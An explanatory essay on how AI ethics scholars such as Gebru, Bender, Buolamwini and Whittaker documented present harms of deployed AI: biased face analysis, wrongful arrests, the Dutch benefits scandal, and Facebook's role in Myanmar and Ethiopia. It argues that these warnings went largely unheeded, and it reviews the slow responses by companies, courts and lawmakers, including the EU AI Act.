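# AI ethics scholars on present AI harms as warnings already ignored

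## The scholars and the harms they documented

People who worry about advanced AI often ask whether governments and companies would heed the warning in time if an AI system caused a serious accident short of a catastrophe. Several prominent AI ethics researchers answer that society has already had many such warnings over many years and has done little about them.

A *warning shot* is an AI incident serious enough to alert people to a larger danger, but not so serious that it is too late to act. The term is common among AI safety researchers, who mainly worry about loss of control over advanced AI and other catastrophic risks from it. They often have in mind *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. AI ethics scholars study the harm that deployed AI systems do to people and who is accountable for it. Their evidence is *present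 harms*, the damage that AI and automated decision systems already do, such as wrongful arrests, biased decisions and the spread of falsehood or hatred.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, co-wrote two of the field's founding works. One is an audit of face-analysis software, meaning a systematic test by people outside the team that built it. The other is a critique of large language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots, which learn from vast amounts of text to continue text. Joy Buolamwini led the audit and founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI. Emily M. Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, was joint first author of the critique and coined its best-known phrase, "stochastic parrot". Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team with Gebru, was lead author of the 2019 proposal for "model cards", short documents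 that record what a model is for and how well it works for different groups. Deborah Raji, a co-author of that proposal, studies audits and what companies do after them. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, writes about surveillance and the few companies that control the data and computing power behind AI. Alex Hanna, a sociologist, co-wrote *The AI Con* with Bender, which criticizes the AI industry's promises.

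Hanna is also director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a nonprofit that Gebru launched a year to the day after her exit from Google. In its founding announcement, *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), DAIR promised research rooted in communities and free from the influence of large technology companies. It works from the belief that AI is not inevitable and that its harms are preventable, according to *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*, the MacArthur Foundation's page on its $800,000 grant to DAIR in 2025.

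### Gender Shades

By 2017 several companies sold face-analysis software, and buyers had little way of knowing how well it worked, or for whom. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) measured how well it performed one simple task, guessing from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman.

Buolamwini and Gebru first needed a fair set of test faces. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of one existing collection and 86.2 percent of another, so a program could fail on dark-skinned women and still score well. The two researchers assembled their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked these countries for the share of women in their parliaments and for the spread of skin tones. Buolamwini, Gebru and a third person labeled the portraits for sex and for skin type on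 the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point scale that dermatologists use, and a surgical dermatologist decided the final skin-type labels. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. Buolamwini and Gebru then used the portraits to test products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company.

| Share of faces labeled wrongly | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
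| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Two of the three products misclassified about one in three dark-skinned women while making almost no mistakes on light-skinned men. A vendor would be tempted to advertise the overall accuracy in the bottom row, 88 to 94 percent, which doesn't show this gap. Darker-skinned women were 21.3 percent of the people in the collection and accounted for at least 61 percent of the errors.

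The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the photographs were good and skin tones varied widely, and found the same pattern. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned South African women and no one in any other group. The two researchers did not attribute the errors to skin tone itself, since the companies' training photographs may also have lacked certain facial shapes or ways of presenting as a woman.

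*Gender Shades* tested software that guesses a person's sex from a photo of their face. Journalists often describe it as a study of facial recognition, as MIT Technology Review does in *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), but matching a face to a name is a different task, which Buolamwini and Gebru left to future work. American police forces already had access to face recognition networks covering at least 117 million people, and the two researchers warned that a confident mismatch could lead to a false accusation. All three companies whose software they tested later released versions with smaller gaps in accuracy between groups.

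### On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots

The second work extended the same concern from images to text. Gebru told the podcast Reimagining the Internet that colleagues at Google had been asking her team what to watch for in large language models, while the big companies raced to build bigger ones. She asked Bender for a paper she could cite. Bender had none but sent her an outline for one the next day. The outline became *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, a survey of existing research with four main warnings.

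One concern was the energy and money needed to train language models. Bender and colleagues cited an estimate that a single training procedure, which included an automated search for the best model design, had emitted 284 metric tons of carbon dioxide, while an average person emits about 5 tons a year. That was an extreme case, since training BERT, a Google language model, took about as much energy as one flight across the United States. They objected as much to who was harmed by the emissions as to the total. They asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives or in flooded parts of Sudan to suffer the climate effects of English-language models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. Computing bills also kept poorer researchers out. For one translation task, a gain of 0.1 points on a standard quality score cost about $150,000.

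Training datasets had also grown too large for anyone to check, a problem Bender and colleagues called "documentation debt". They disputed the assumption that so much text must represent everyone. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67 percent of American Reddit users were men and 64 percent were aged 18 to 29. Filtering the data could make the skew worse. The makers of one large dataset removed every page that contained any of about 400 words, most of them sexual, and so probably discarded much that gay and transgender people had written for one another. Bender and colleagues proposed that developers collect only as much text as they could document.

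A language model absorbs the prejudices in the text it learns from. Earlier researchers had found that BERT associated phrases about disability with negative words and that GPT-3 could produce abuse from a harmless prompt. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" predicted a loop in which people publish biased machine-written text and developers train the next model on it. The paper was most concerned about models inside systems that sort or classify, because neither the user nor the person being judged can see the bias. Audits help only partly, since an auditor has to know beforehand which groups to test for.

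"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" takes its title from its last warning. Readers habitually work out what a writer meant, even when there is no writer. Bender and colleagues argued that a language model has learned only which forms of words tend to go together, "without any reference to meaning", so readers supply the meaning they find in its text. They called the model a parrot for this reason, and "stochastic" because it picks its words by probability. Extremists could use such text to fill a message board with imaginary sympathizers. Ordinary mistakes could also do harm, as when Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Bender and colleagues stressed that no one is accountable for such text when it enters a conversation. They added that if models could pass tests of language understanding without understanding,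 the field might be wasting its effort on making them bigger.

### The departures from Google

Most of the contributors worked at Google, which reviews its researchers' papers before publication. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that in November 2020 a vice president, Megan Kacholia, ordered her to retract the paper. Gebru learned of the objections only when her manager read them to her from a confidential document, and nobody would tell her who had written it. She spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page reply. Kacholia then asked her to confirm that she had either withdrawn the paper or removed the authors' names. Gebru responded by setting conditions for staying. She also told colleagues on an internal mailing list for women and their allies to stop writing documents about diversity because "it doesn't make a difference". On December 2 she announced that Google had fired her.

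Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave staff a different account in an email that Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces alongside Gebru's. He wrote that the authors had given reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks and had submitted the paper without waiting for a response. He also wrote that the paper "ignored too much relevant research", particularly on more efficient models and ways to reduce bias. According to Dean, Gebru had demanded the names of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted and had said she would otherwise leave and work on an end date. He wrote that Google accepted her decision to resign.

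Both sides agree that Gebru set conditions, but they disagree on whether that was a resignation. Gebru said she had asked to settle a last date after her vacation; Google closed her account before she got back. The company's message to her, which NDTV quoted, also complained that parts of her email to the list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". An employer simply accepting a resignation would not need to add that complaint, so "fired" seems the better word. Dean's scholarly objection is harder to judge. The draft did mention some of the work he said it ignored, though it called those efforts insufficient. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive disclosures and "never for the quality of the literature review", as MIT Technology Review reported.

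Mitchell's dismissal on February 19, 2021, stemmed more from Gebru's dismissal than from the paper itself. *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (Axios, 2021) cites a source who said Mitchell had been searching company correspondence for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Google said that Mitchell had broken its code of conduct and had taken confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Mitchell wrote on Twitter that the team was "being increasingly punished" for the trauma of Gebru's firing, according to Bloomberg News' *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021). When the paper came out in March, its author list included "Shmargaret Shmitchell" but omitted three other contributors. Bender later credited them by name in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2022). One of the three still worked at Google and, according to Gebru,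 did not have permission to sign.

Gebru concluded from the dispute that technology companies would not regulate themselves, and that researchers inside them needed legal protection and outside oversight. One dispute at one company is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, but Google was among the firms best placed to act on the paper's warnings, and its managers first responded by trying to stop publication.

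### How the warnings have fared

The warning about energy has held up well. Models have become more efficient, as Dean said they would, but total energy use has kept rising. The International Energy Agency projects that the world's data centers will double their electricity use by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, November 2026).

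Some developers did the opposite of what the authors asked for on documentation. Gebru told Reimagining the Internet, not long after the release of ChatGPT, that OpenAI no longer disclosed its models' design or training data. In Scientific American's 2026 interview *Timnit Gebru*, she listed transparency and documentation among the basic practices that the field still neglects. She is not a neutral judge of her own predictions, but what a company publishes is easy to check. The record on bias is more mixed. Developers now pay workers to label toxic text and use the labels to build filters, which reduces open abuse. These filters do not change whose views fill the data, and in Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) Gebru still described those views as "overwhelmingly Western and male".

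The claim about understanding has held up worst. When early reports described chatbots passing exams, Gebru answered that the exams were probably in the training data, which was a fair reply at the time. That reply does not work for new mathematics. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture in the theory of computation open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The models could not have copied a proof that did not exist. Both proofs also come in versions that a computer program can check line by line, so a generous reader cannot have supplied the sense in them.

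One can still maintain that a language model means nothing by what it writes. Bender's own position has, if anything, broadened. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bender argues that the term "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. But the parrot metaphor was a misleading guide to what language models would be able to do. The warnings about harm do not depend on that metaphor. Police made an arrest based on Facebook's translation of Arabic, and they could have done so whether or not the program understood the language. People are also likely to check a system's output less as its record improves.

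## The argument that the warnings came and were ignored

Two years after "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" came out, people who feared a very different danger cited it to support their case. On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. By the end of the month more than 1,800 people had signed it, including Elon Musk, whose foundation is a major donor to the institute. The paper was one of twelve pieces of research the letter cited, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023).

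Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major replied on March 31 in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), writing that AI's harms "are real and present and follow from the acts of people and corporations". Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* (2023) reported that they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to tell synthetic media from real media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* (2023) quotes their own list of dangers: the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft", the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also denied that the race for larger models was inevitable, calling it "a set of decisions driven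 by the profit motive".

Gebru was baffled that the institute had cited the paper, asking, "They basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper?", according to Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash* (2023). Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that by citing an author, the institute claimed that person's support for one sentence, not for the whole letter. He also said people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously.

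### The argument in steps

Some AI developers expect that serious regulation will have to wait for a disaster. Phillip Isola, a computer scientist at MIT who signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, that many people take the pragmatic view that "you need the first catastrophe to regulate it". AI ethics scholars rarely use the term "warning shot", but their writings together supply an argument against relying on one:

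1. Researchers foresaw or documented the harms of deployed AI.
2. They told the people who were able to act.
3. Those people did little.
4. The causes of their inaction still operate.
5. The next incident will therefore probably meet a similar response.

The scholars themselves assert the first three steps. Whittaker and Gebru describe the causes in interviews, and Gebru said in 2026 that they were still active. The forecast at the end is a reconstruction.

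Researchers foresaw some harms earlier than others. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" forecast harms more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, while "Gender Shades" diagnosed faults in products already on sale. Developers could also miss the danger. Yu-Ting Kuo, a former Microsoft vice president, told Struckman and Kupiec that his team had released a face recognition system in 2015 without considering that government agencies might use it to harm citizens.

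By 2023, ignorance of AI's harms was a poor excuse. In their Scientific American essay *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Hanna and Bender (2023) listed wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, hate speech in languages other than English, and wage theft by software that manages workers. They later wrote a book about the industry's hype, *The AI Con* (2025). Raji stated her priorities in the title of a 2023 essay, *AI's Present Matters More Than Its Imagined Future*.

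Companies and lawmakers heard many of these warnings directly. Google's managers had read the Stochastic Parrots draft before they tried to stop it. Mitchell (2024) testified about her work on AI's harms to members of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, at their invitation. "Ignored" must therefore mean that companies and lawmakers listened and then failed to act, a claim that can be checked against the record.

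### Why the warnings had little effect

Past neglect predicts future neglect only if its causes persist. If officials were slow because AI was new to them, they should do better next time. The scholars point instead to causes that experience alone would not remove.

Whittaker thinks the response depends on who gets hurt. In a 2023 interview with Slate, quoted in the blog post *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she objected that some arguments about existential risk imply that society should "wait until the people who are most privileged now" are threatened before it considers a risk big enough to care about. Low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people were already at risk, she said, and waiting was another way of "sitting on our hands while these harms play out". People with little money or influence also find it harder to sue a company or get a legislator's attention.

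Whittaker sees the same bias in whose warnings are taken seriously. She said in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'* (2023) that the earliest and most concrete concerns had generally come from women, particularly women of color. Much of the press paid attention when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google in 2023 to warn that AI could destroy humanity. Whittaker had earlier organized Google employees against a contract to build machine vision for military drones. She says Google forced her out in 2019, while the company says she chose to leave. She argued that warnings only work if the people who give them are safe, and she faulted Hinton for not supporting colleagues who lost their jobs.

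Self-policing is another obstacle, because a company usually decides what to test, what to publish and whether to fix what it finds, while other people bear most of the harm. Data & Society's *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023) rejected further self-regulation and called for laws that protect people's rights. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru accused Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei of marketing their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" while lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" to escape liability under existing laws. She called this *regulatory capture*, in which an industry's rules come to serve the companies they should restrain. Corporate money also shapes research, and Gebru told Scientific American that scientists' funding "needs to come from a different place".

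Finally, talk of machines with a will of their own can hide the people responsible. If a newspaper reports that an algorithm "decided" to reject a tenant, the reader may forget the firm that sold the software and the landlord who relied on it. *Stochastic Parrots* instead traced harm to the acts of people and corporations. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, complained that people like Altman "position accountability right out into the future", according to the AI Now Institute's *Sam Altman sells superintelligent sunshine as protestors call for AGI pause* (2023). The evidence for this cause is thinner. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research survey, concludes that human-like descriptions can lead institutions to overstate a system's independence and obscure the human decisions behind it, but that whether they also draw attention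 away from present harms needs more study.

These explanations don't all support the same forecast. If warnings were ignored because the victims lacked power, an incident that hits banks or government ministries should bring a faster response than a wrongful arrest. Self-policing gives more reason for pessimism, because the company whose system failed would hold much of the evidence whoever the victims were. A dramatic failure by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks through a series of its own actions, would also invite the kind of talk that excuses its developer. The next incident therefore won't necessarily go the same way. Officials may well respond quickly to harm that reaches powerful people but still leave testing and disclosure to the companies.

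According to the publisher's description of her book *Deep Unlearning*, due in February 2027, Gebru comes to understand that people could have chosen differently at every step "and still can".

### What the neglect could mean

People who contrast present harms with warnings of catastrophe may be making different claims. In the argument in steps, institutions' past conduct is evidence of how they will behave. This doesn't require doubting AI's abilities, although several of the scholars do. Whittaker told Fast Company that people could still "unplug the servers". Gebru told the podcast host Gil Duran in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (2026) that "magical machine gods don't exist". AI's progress in 2026 makes it harder to be confident about its limits. But if AI soon surpassed people at everything, the same companies and legislatures would have to deal with its accidents, and their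 record would matter more because the stakes would be higher. AI safety researchers can accept this argument without giving up their own fears.

A different claim is that the catastrophe has already come for the people AI harms. Hinton had said on CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Whittaker answered in the same Fast Company interview that he really meant "Those aren't existential to me". In *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, an extract from her book *Unmasking AI* (2023), Buolamwini pointed out that AI systems can already endanger lives, as when police falsely identify someone or a self-driving car fails to detect pedestrians. She called such systems "more dangerous than hypothetical 'sentient' AI systems because they are real".

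This is a strong moral objection to treating an injured person as a mere warning for everyone else, but it is weaker as a way to rank risks. Hinton used "existential" to refer to humanity as a whole, while Whittaker used it to refer to individual lives, so they were partly discussing different things. Certainty alone also doesn't make one danger greater than another. A small chance of a disaster that kills millions can deserve as much effort as a smaller harm that is sure to happen, which is why governments prepare for pandemics.

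Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, connects present AI harms to existential risk. Most writers on existential risk imagine what *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls a "decisive" event, such as a superintelligent system overpowering humanity. Under her "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and interact. Each one leaves political and economic systems less able to absorb the next, until a shock causes a collapse from which humanity can't recover. She compares this with climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

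Her main example takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals have turned household devices into networks for attacking power grids. An AI-driven cyberattack then causes blackouts across three continents. Markets crash, years of disinformation hinder efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No single AI system causes the collapse, and AI ethics scholars study some of the harms that lead to it.

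Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but economies recovered from it, and her hypothesis requires a collapse with no recovery. She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many small effects, and answers that a network of oversight bodies could watch for critical thresholds, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system. She leaves open where those thresholds lie and acknowledges that researchers still have to build and test the necessary models. Her hypothesis describes one way catastrophe could happen but doesn't show how likely it is.

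If Kasirzadeh is right, repairing present harms also protects against catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), which Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut co-wrote, had already made a related case. The open letter also cited Dori-Hacohen's work, and she too objected. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters, referring to threats such as climate change and nuclear war. Kasirzadeh's scenario, however, assumes very capable AI, including systems that help small laboratories develop deadlier pathogens, so people who think AI will remain weak can't rely on it.

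### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many AI ethics scholars add that warnings of extinction make the neglect of present harms worse. Crawford and Calo argued in *There is a blind spot in AI research* (2016) that fears about the future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. This complaint became common in 2023, when extinction warnings made the front pages. Raji said that a "sci-fi narrative" was drawing people away from problems they could start working on immediately, and Buolamwini feared that it would divert money and lawmakers' attention. Nature's editors urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", a call that *Big bang, low bar* (2024) recounts and answers.

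Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. Participants read five news items about either existential risks, AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers made the items by having ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

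If extinction stories distract people from immediate harms, participants who read them should rate those harms lower. The table shows how their ratings differed from those of other participants. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the stories had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses tested. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

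| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Effect of extinction stories | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
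| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The only result that points toward distraction narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. The stories did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but participants in the third experiment still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and similarly report that concern rises when campaigners talk about nearer harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Reading about extinction evidently doesn't make the public forget present harms.

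Not everyone who signed the pause letter cared mainly about extinction. Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a pause, and most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed anyway, and wanted people to deal with "the clear and present danger". The signatories' worries included misinformation, job losses and the concentration of power, much like those in the Stochastic Parrots authors' statement. Concern about present harms led some people to sign, though the sample is too small and self-selected to establish what most of the letter's supporters believed. The press had largely overlooked these signatories in favor of Musk and Tegmark, which gives the letter's critics some support.

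The best reply to the survey evidence is that it measures attitudes, not how lawmakers' time or research money is spent. A participant can raise both ratings at once, but legislatures have limited time for hearings and foundations have limited budgets. Crawford and Calo's original complaint was also about researchers, whom Hoes and Gilardi did not study. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that officials do concentrate on future systems, and cites Britain's AI Security Institute, whose predecessor focused on extreme, hypothetical risks. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risk were about such risks.

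Other evidence from the same months suggests that officials and funders still acted on present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. That August, after the wave of extinction warnings, the Ford Foundation granted $1.33 million to Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League and $1.1 million to DAIR. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the surge of investment in AI than talk of extinction, and that it would also explain why more people began to worry about extinction. It grants that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from present harms. None of this evidence shows what officials and funders would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction, so the claim that the warnings distracted institutions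 remains unproven.

The main argument does not depend on blaming the debate about superintelligence. Extinction warnings became prominent in politics only in 2023, five years after *Gender Shades* and long after Google fired Gebru. The debate had barely reached governments before then, so it can't be the main reason for the weak response in those years.

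## How companies and governments responded to documented harms

Officials can easily hold hearings and companies can apologize, so a fair test of their response is whether a *binding measure* followed, meaning a law, court order, penalty or enforceable settlement rather than an inquiry or a voluntary promise. In every case, the facts that matter are when the public learned of the harm, who suffered it, what companies and officials did, how long the first binding measure took, and whether anyone enforced it.

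### Bias

All three companies named in *Gender Shades* released new versions of their systems within seven months of the audit. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Darker-skinned women labeled wrongly | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
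| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

Public naming seems to have prompted improvements, but only at the companies named. The comparison is incomplete because the first audit did not test Amazon or Kairos, which may also have been improving. The repairs were also voluntary. Amazon, which sold face recognition to police, disputed the second audit, arguing that guessing a person's sex is a different task from matching a face.

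Dutch parents waited much longer for a response. The tax authority used a risk classification model, described in Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of inaccuracy. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, DutchNews.nl (2021) reported. Officials often demanded that parents repay years of benefits because of small mistakes. They falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, mostly from low-income families and disproportionately from ethnic minorities, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). One mother, whose ordeal lasted nine years, told the Politico journalist Melissa Heikkilä that she had at first thought her bill was "a big mistake".

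The Dutch national ombudsman criticized the tax authority's treatment of such parents in August 2017, and the use of the algorithm became public in 2019. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, though the prime minister's party won the election two months later. In December 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros for discriminatory use of nationality data. The state also promised each wronged parent at least 30,000 euros.

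The scandal brought down the Dutch government in 2021, but it did not lead officials to fix similar systems. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) describes a discriminatory fraud detection system at DUO, the agency that pays Dutch student grants. DUO kept using the system until 2023.

In an early public warning about hiring software, Reuters reported in October 2018 that Amazon had scrapped an experimental recruiting program that marked down résumés containing the word "women's". In late 2021, New York City passed a law on automated hiring tools, the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial software. After two delays, the city began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers that screen applicants with a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it each year for differences by sex and race, and they must publish the results and notify applicants. Fines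 run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students posing as job seekers checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, which covers a program only if its output replaces human judgment, overrules it or counts for more than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether their program meets that definition, so two firms could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many employers are breaking the law.

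Even the published audits are hard to interpret. In nearly all of them, less-favored groups passed the screening at more than 80 percent of the most-favored group's rate. Under the usual American rule of thumb, a lower figure is grounds for suspecting discrimination. An employer with a result that low has good reason not to publish it, because a rejected applicant could use it in court. The city's law lets employers keep using a tool even if they publish a bad result.

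The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes a later state audit of how the city enforced the law. Enforcement depended on complaints, but 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems among the same 32. The auditors called the enforcement "ineffective", and the department agreed to most of their recommendations.

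### Surveillance

San Francisco banned its police from using face recognition in May 2019 and Oakland did so that July, about a year before a wrongful arrest in Detroit made the danger widely known. Both cities acted on a forecast of harm, contrary to what the ethics scholars' argument would suggest. Boston and Portland, Oregon, passed their bans in June and September 2020, when the Detroit case was already coming to light. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had gotten around local limits by asking neighboring police forces to run searches for them. Virginia and New Orleans loosened their restrictions in 2022.

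Detroit had no ban on face recognition in January 2020, when its police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, on his front lawn as his wife and two young daughters watched. They held him for about 30 hours on suspicion of stealing watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in 2018. State police had run a blurry frame from the shop's camera through face recognition software, which picked out Williams's old driver's license photo. A security contractor who had not seen the theft then chose him from a set of photographs.

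The New York Times reported Williams's arrest in June 2020. Earlier that month, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three companies changed their policies within four days of one another. IBM left the face recognition business, Amazon paused sales of the technology to police for a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell it to American police until Congress regulated it. None of them was responding to Williams's case. Amazon later extended its pause indefinitely. The three companies' promises did not bind specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI.

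Williams sued in 2021, and Detroit settled in June 2024, four years after his story came out. The city paid him $300,000 and agreed that its police may no longer arrest anyone on a face recognition match alone, or on a photo lineup that follows directly from one. A federal court can enforce these terms for four years. The terms are strong, but they cover only one police force. They also came too late for Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested for carjacking in 2023 after another false match, when she was eight months pregnant.

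### Misinformation and hatred

Facebook's software chooses which posts people see, largely by predicting what will hold their attention. In Myanmar in 2014, a false rape accusation that spread on Facebook set off riots in Mandalay in which two people died. A Reuters investigation found that early the next year the company had only two people who could review reported posts in Burmese. In 2017 the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. In March 2018 the head of a United Nations inquiry said social media had played a "determining role" in spreading hatred against them. Facebook removed the army chief's account that August. In November it conceded that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence.

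Despite that lesson, Facebook still had no software for detecting hate speech in Amharic or Oromo when civil war broke out in Ethiopia in November 2020, according to internal documents that Reuters described. These are the country's two most widely spoken languages. In October 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, told the US Senate that Facebook's ranking of posts was fanning ethnic violence in Ethiopia. A month later gunmen killed Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, after posts on Facebook, which his son had reported to the company, named him and called for violence against him.

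This pair of cases supports the scholars' forecast more directly than any other. Within three years of admitting its failure, Facebook faced a similar danger and was again unprepared. It had learned something, though, since it did add reviewers for Ethiopian languages.

The courts have given little relief. Rohingya refugees sued the company, now called Meta, for $150 billion, and a federal judge in California dismissed their case. Meareg's son sued in Kenya, where the High Court ruled in April 2025 that it could hear his claim. Myanmar's government could hardly have protected the Rohingya, since its army was spreading the hatred and carrying out the expulsions.

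### New laws and their delays

The European Union's AI Act is the strongest evidence against the premise that warnings about present harms were ignored. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and much of it addressed harms AI was already causing. The Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and reading emotions at work or school. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on December 2, 2026.

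The Act also sets duties for *high-risk* uses, which remain legal but require safeguards such as human oversight and checks on the data. These uses include hiring, exam scoring, credit, public benefits, and face recognition searches of recorded images, like the one that led police to Williams. Most of these duties were due to take effect in August 2026. In a final vote on June 29, 2026, the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2, 2028 (Council of the EU, 2026).

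One official reason for the delay was that companies had no technical standards to follow. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act regulates too much and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and only bought time. If the new date holds, the duties that would have covered the Dutch benefits model will apply about eight years after the model's existence became public.

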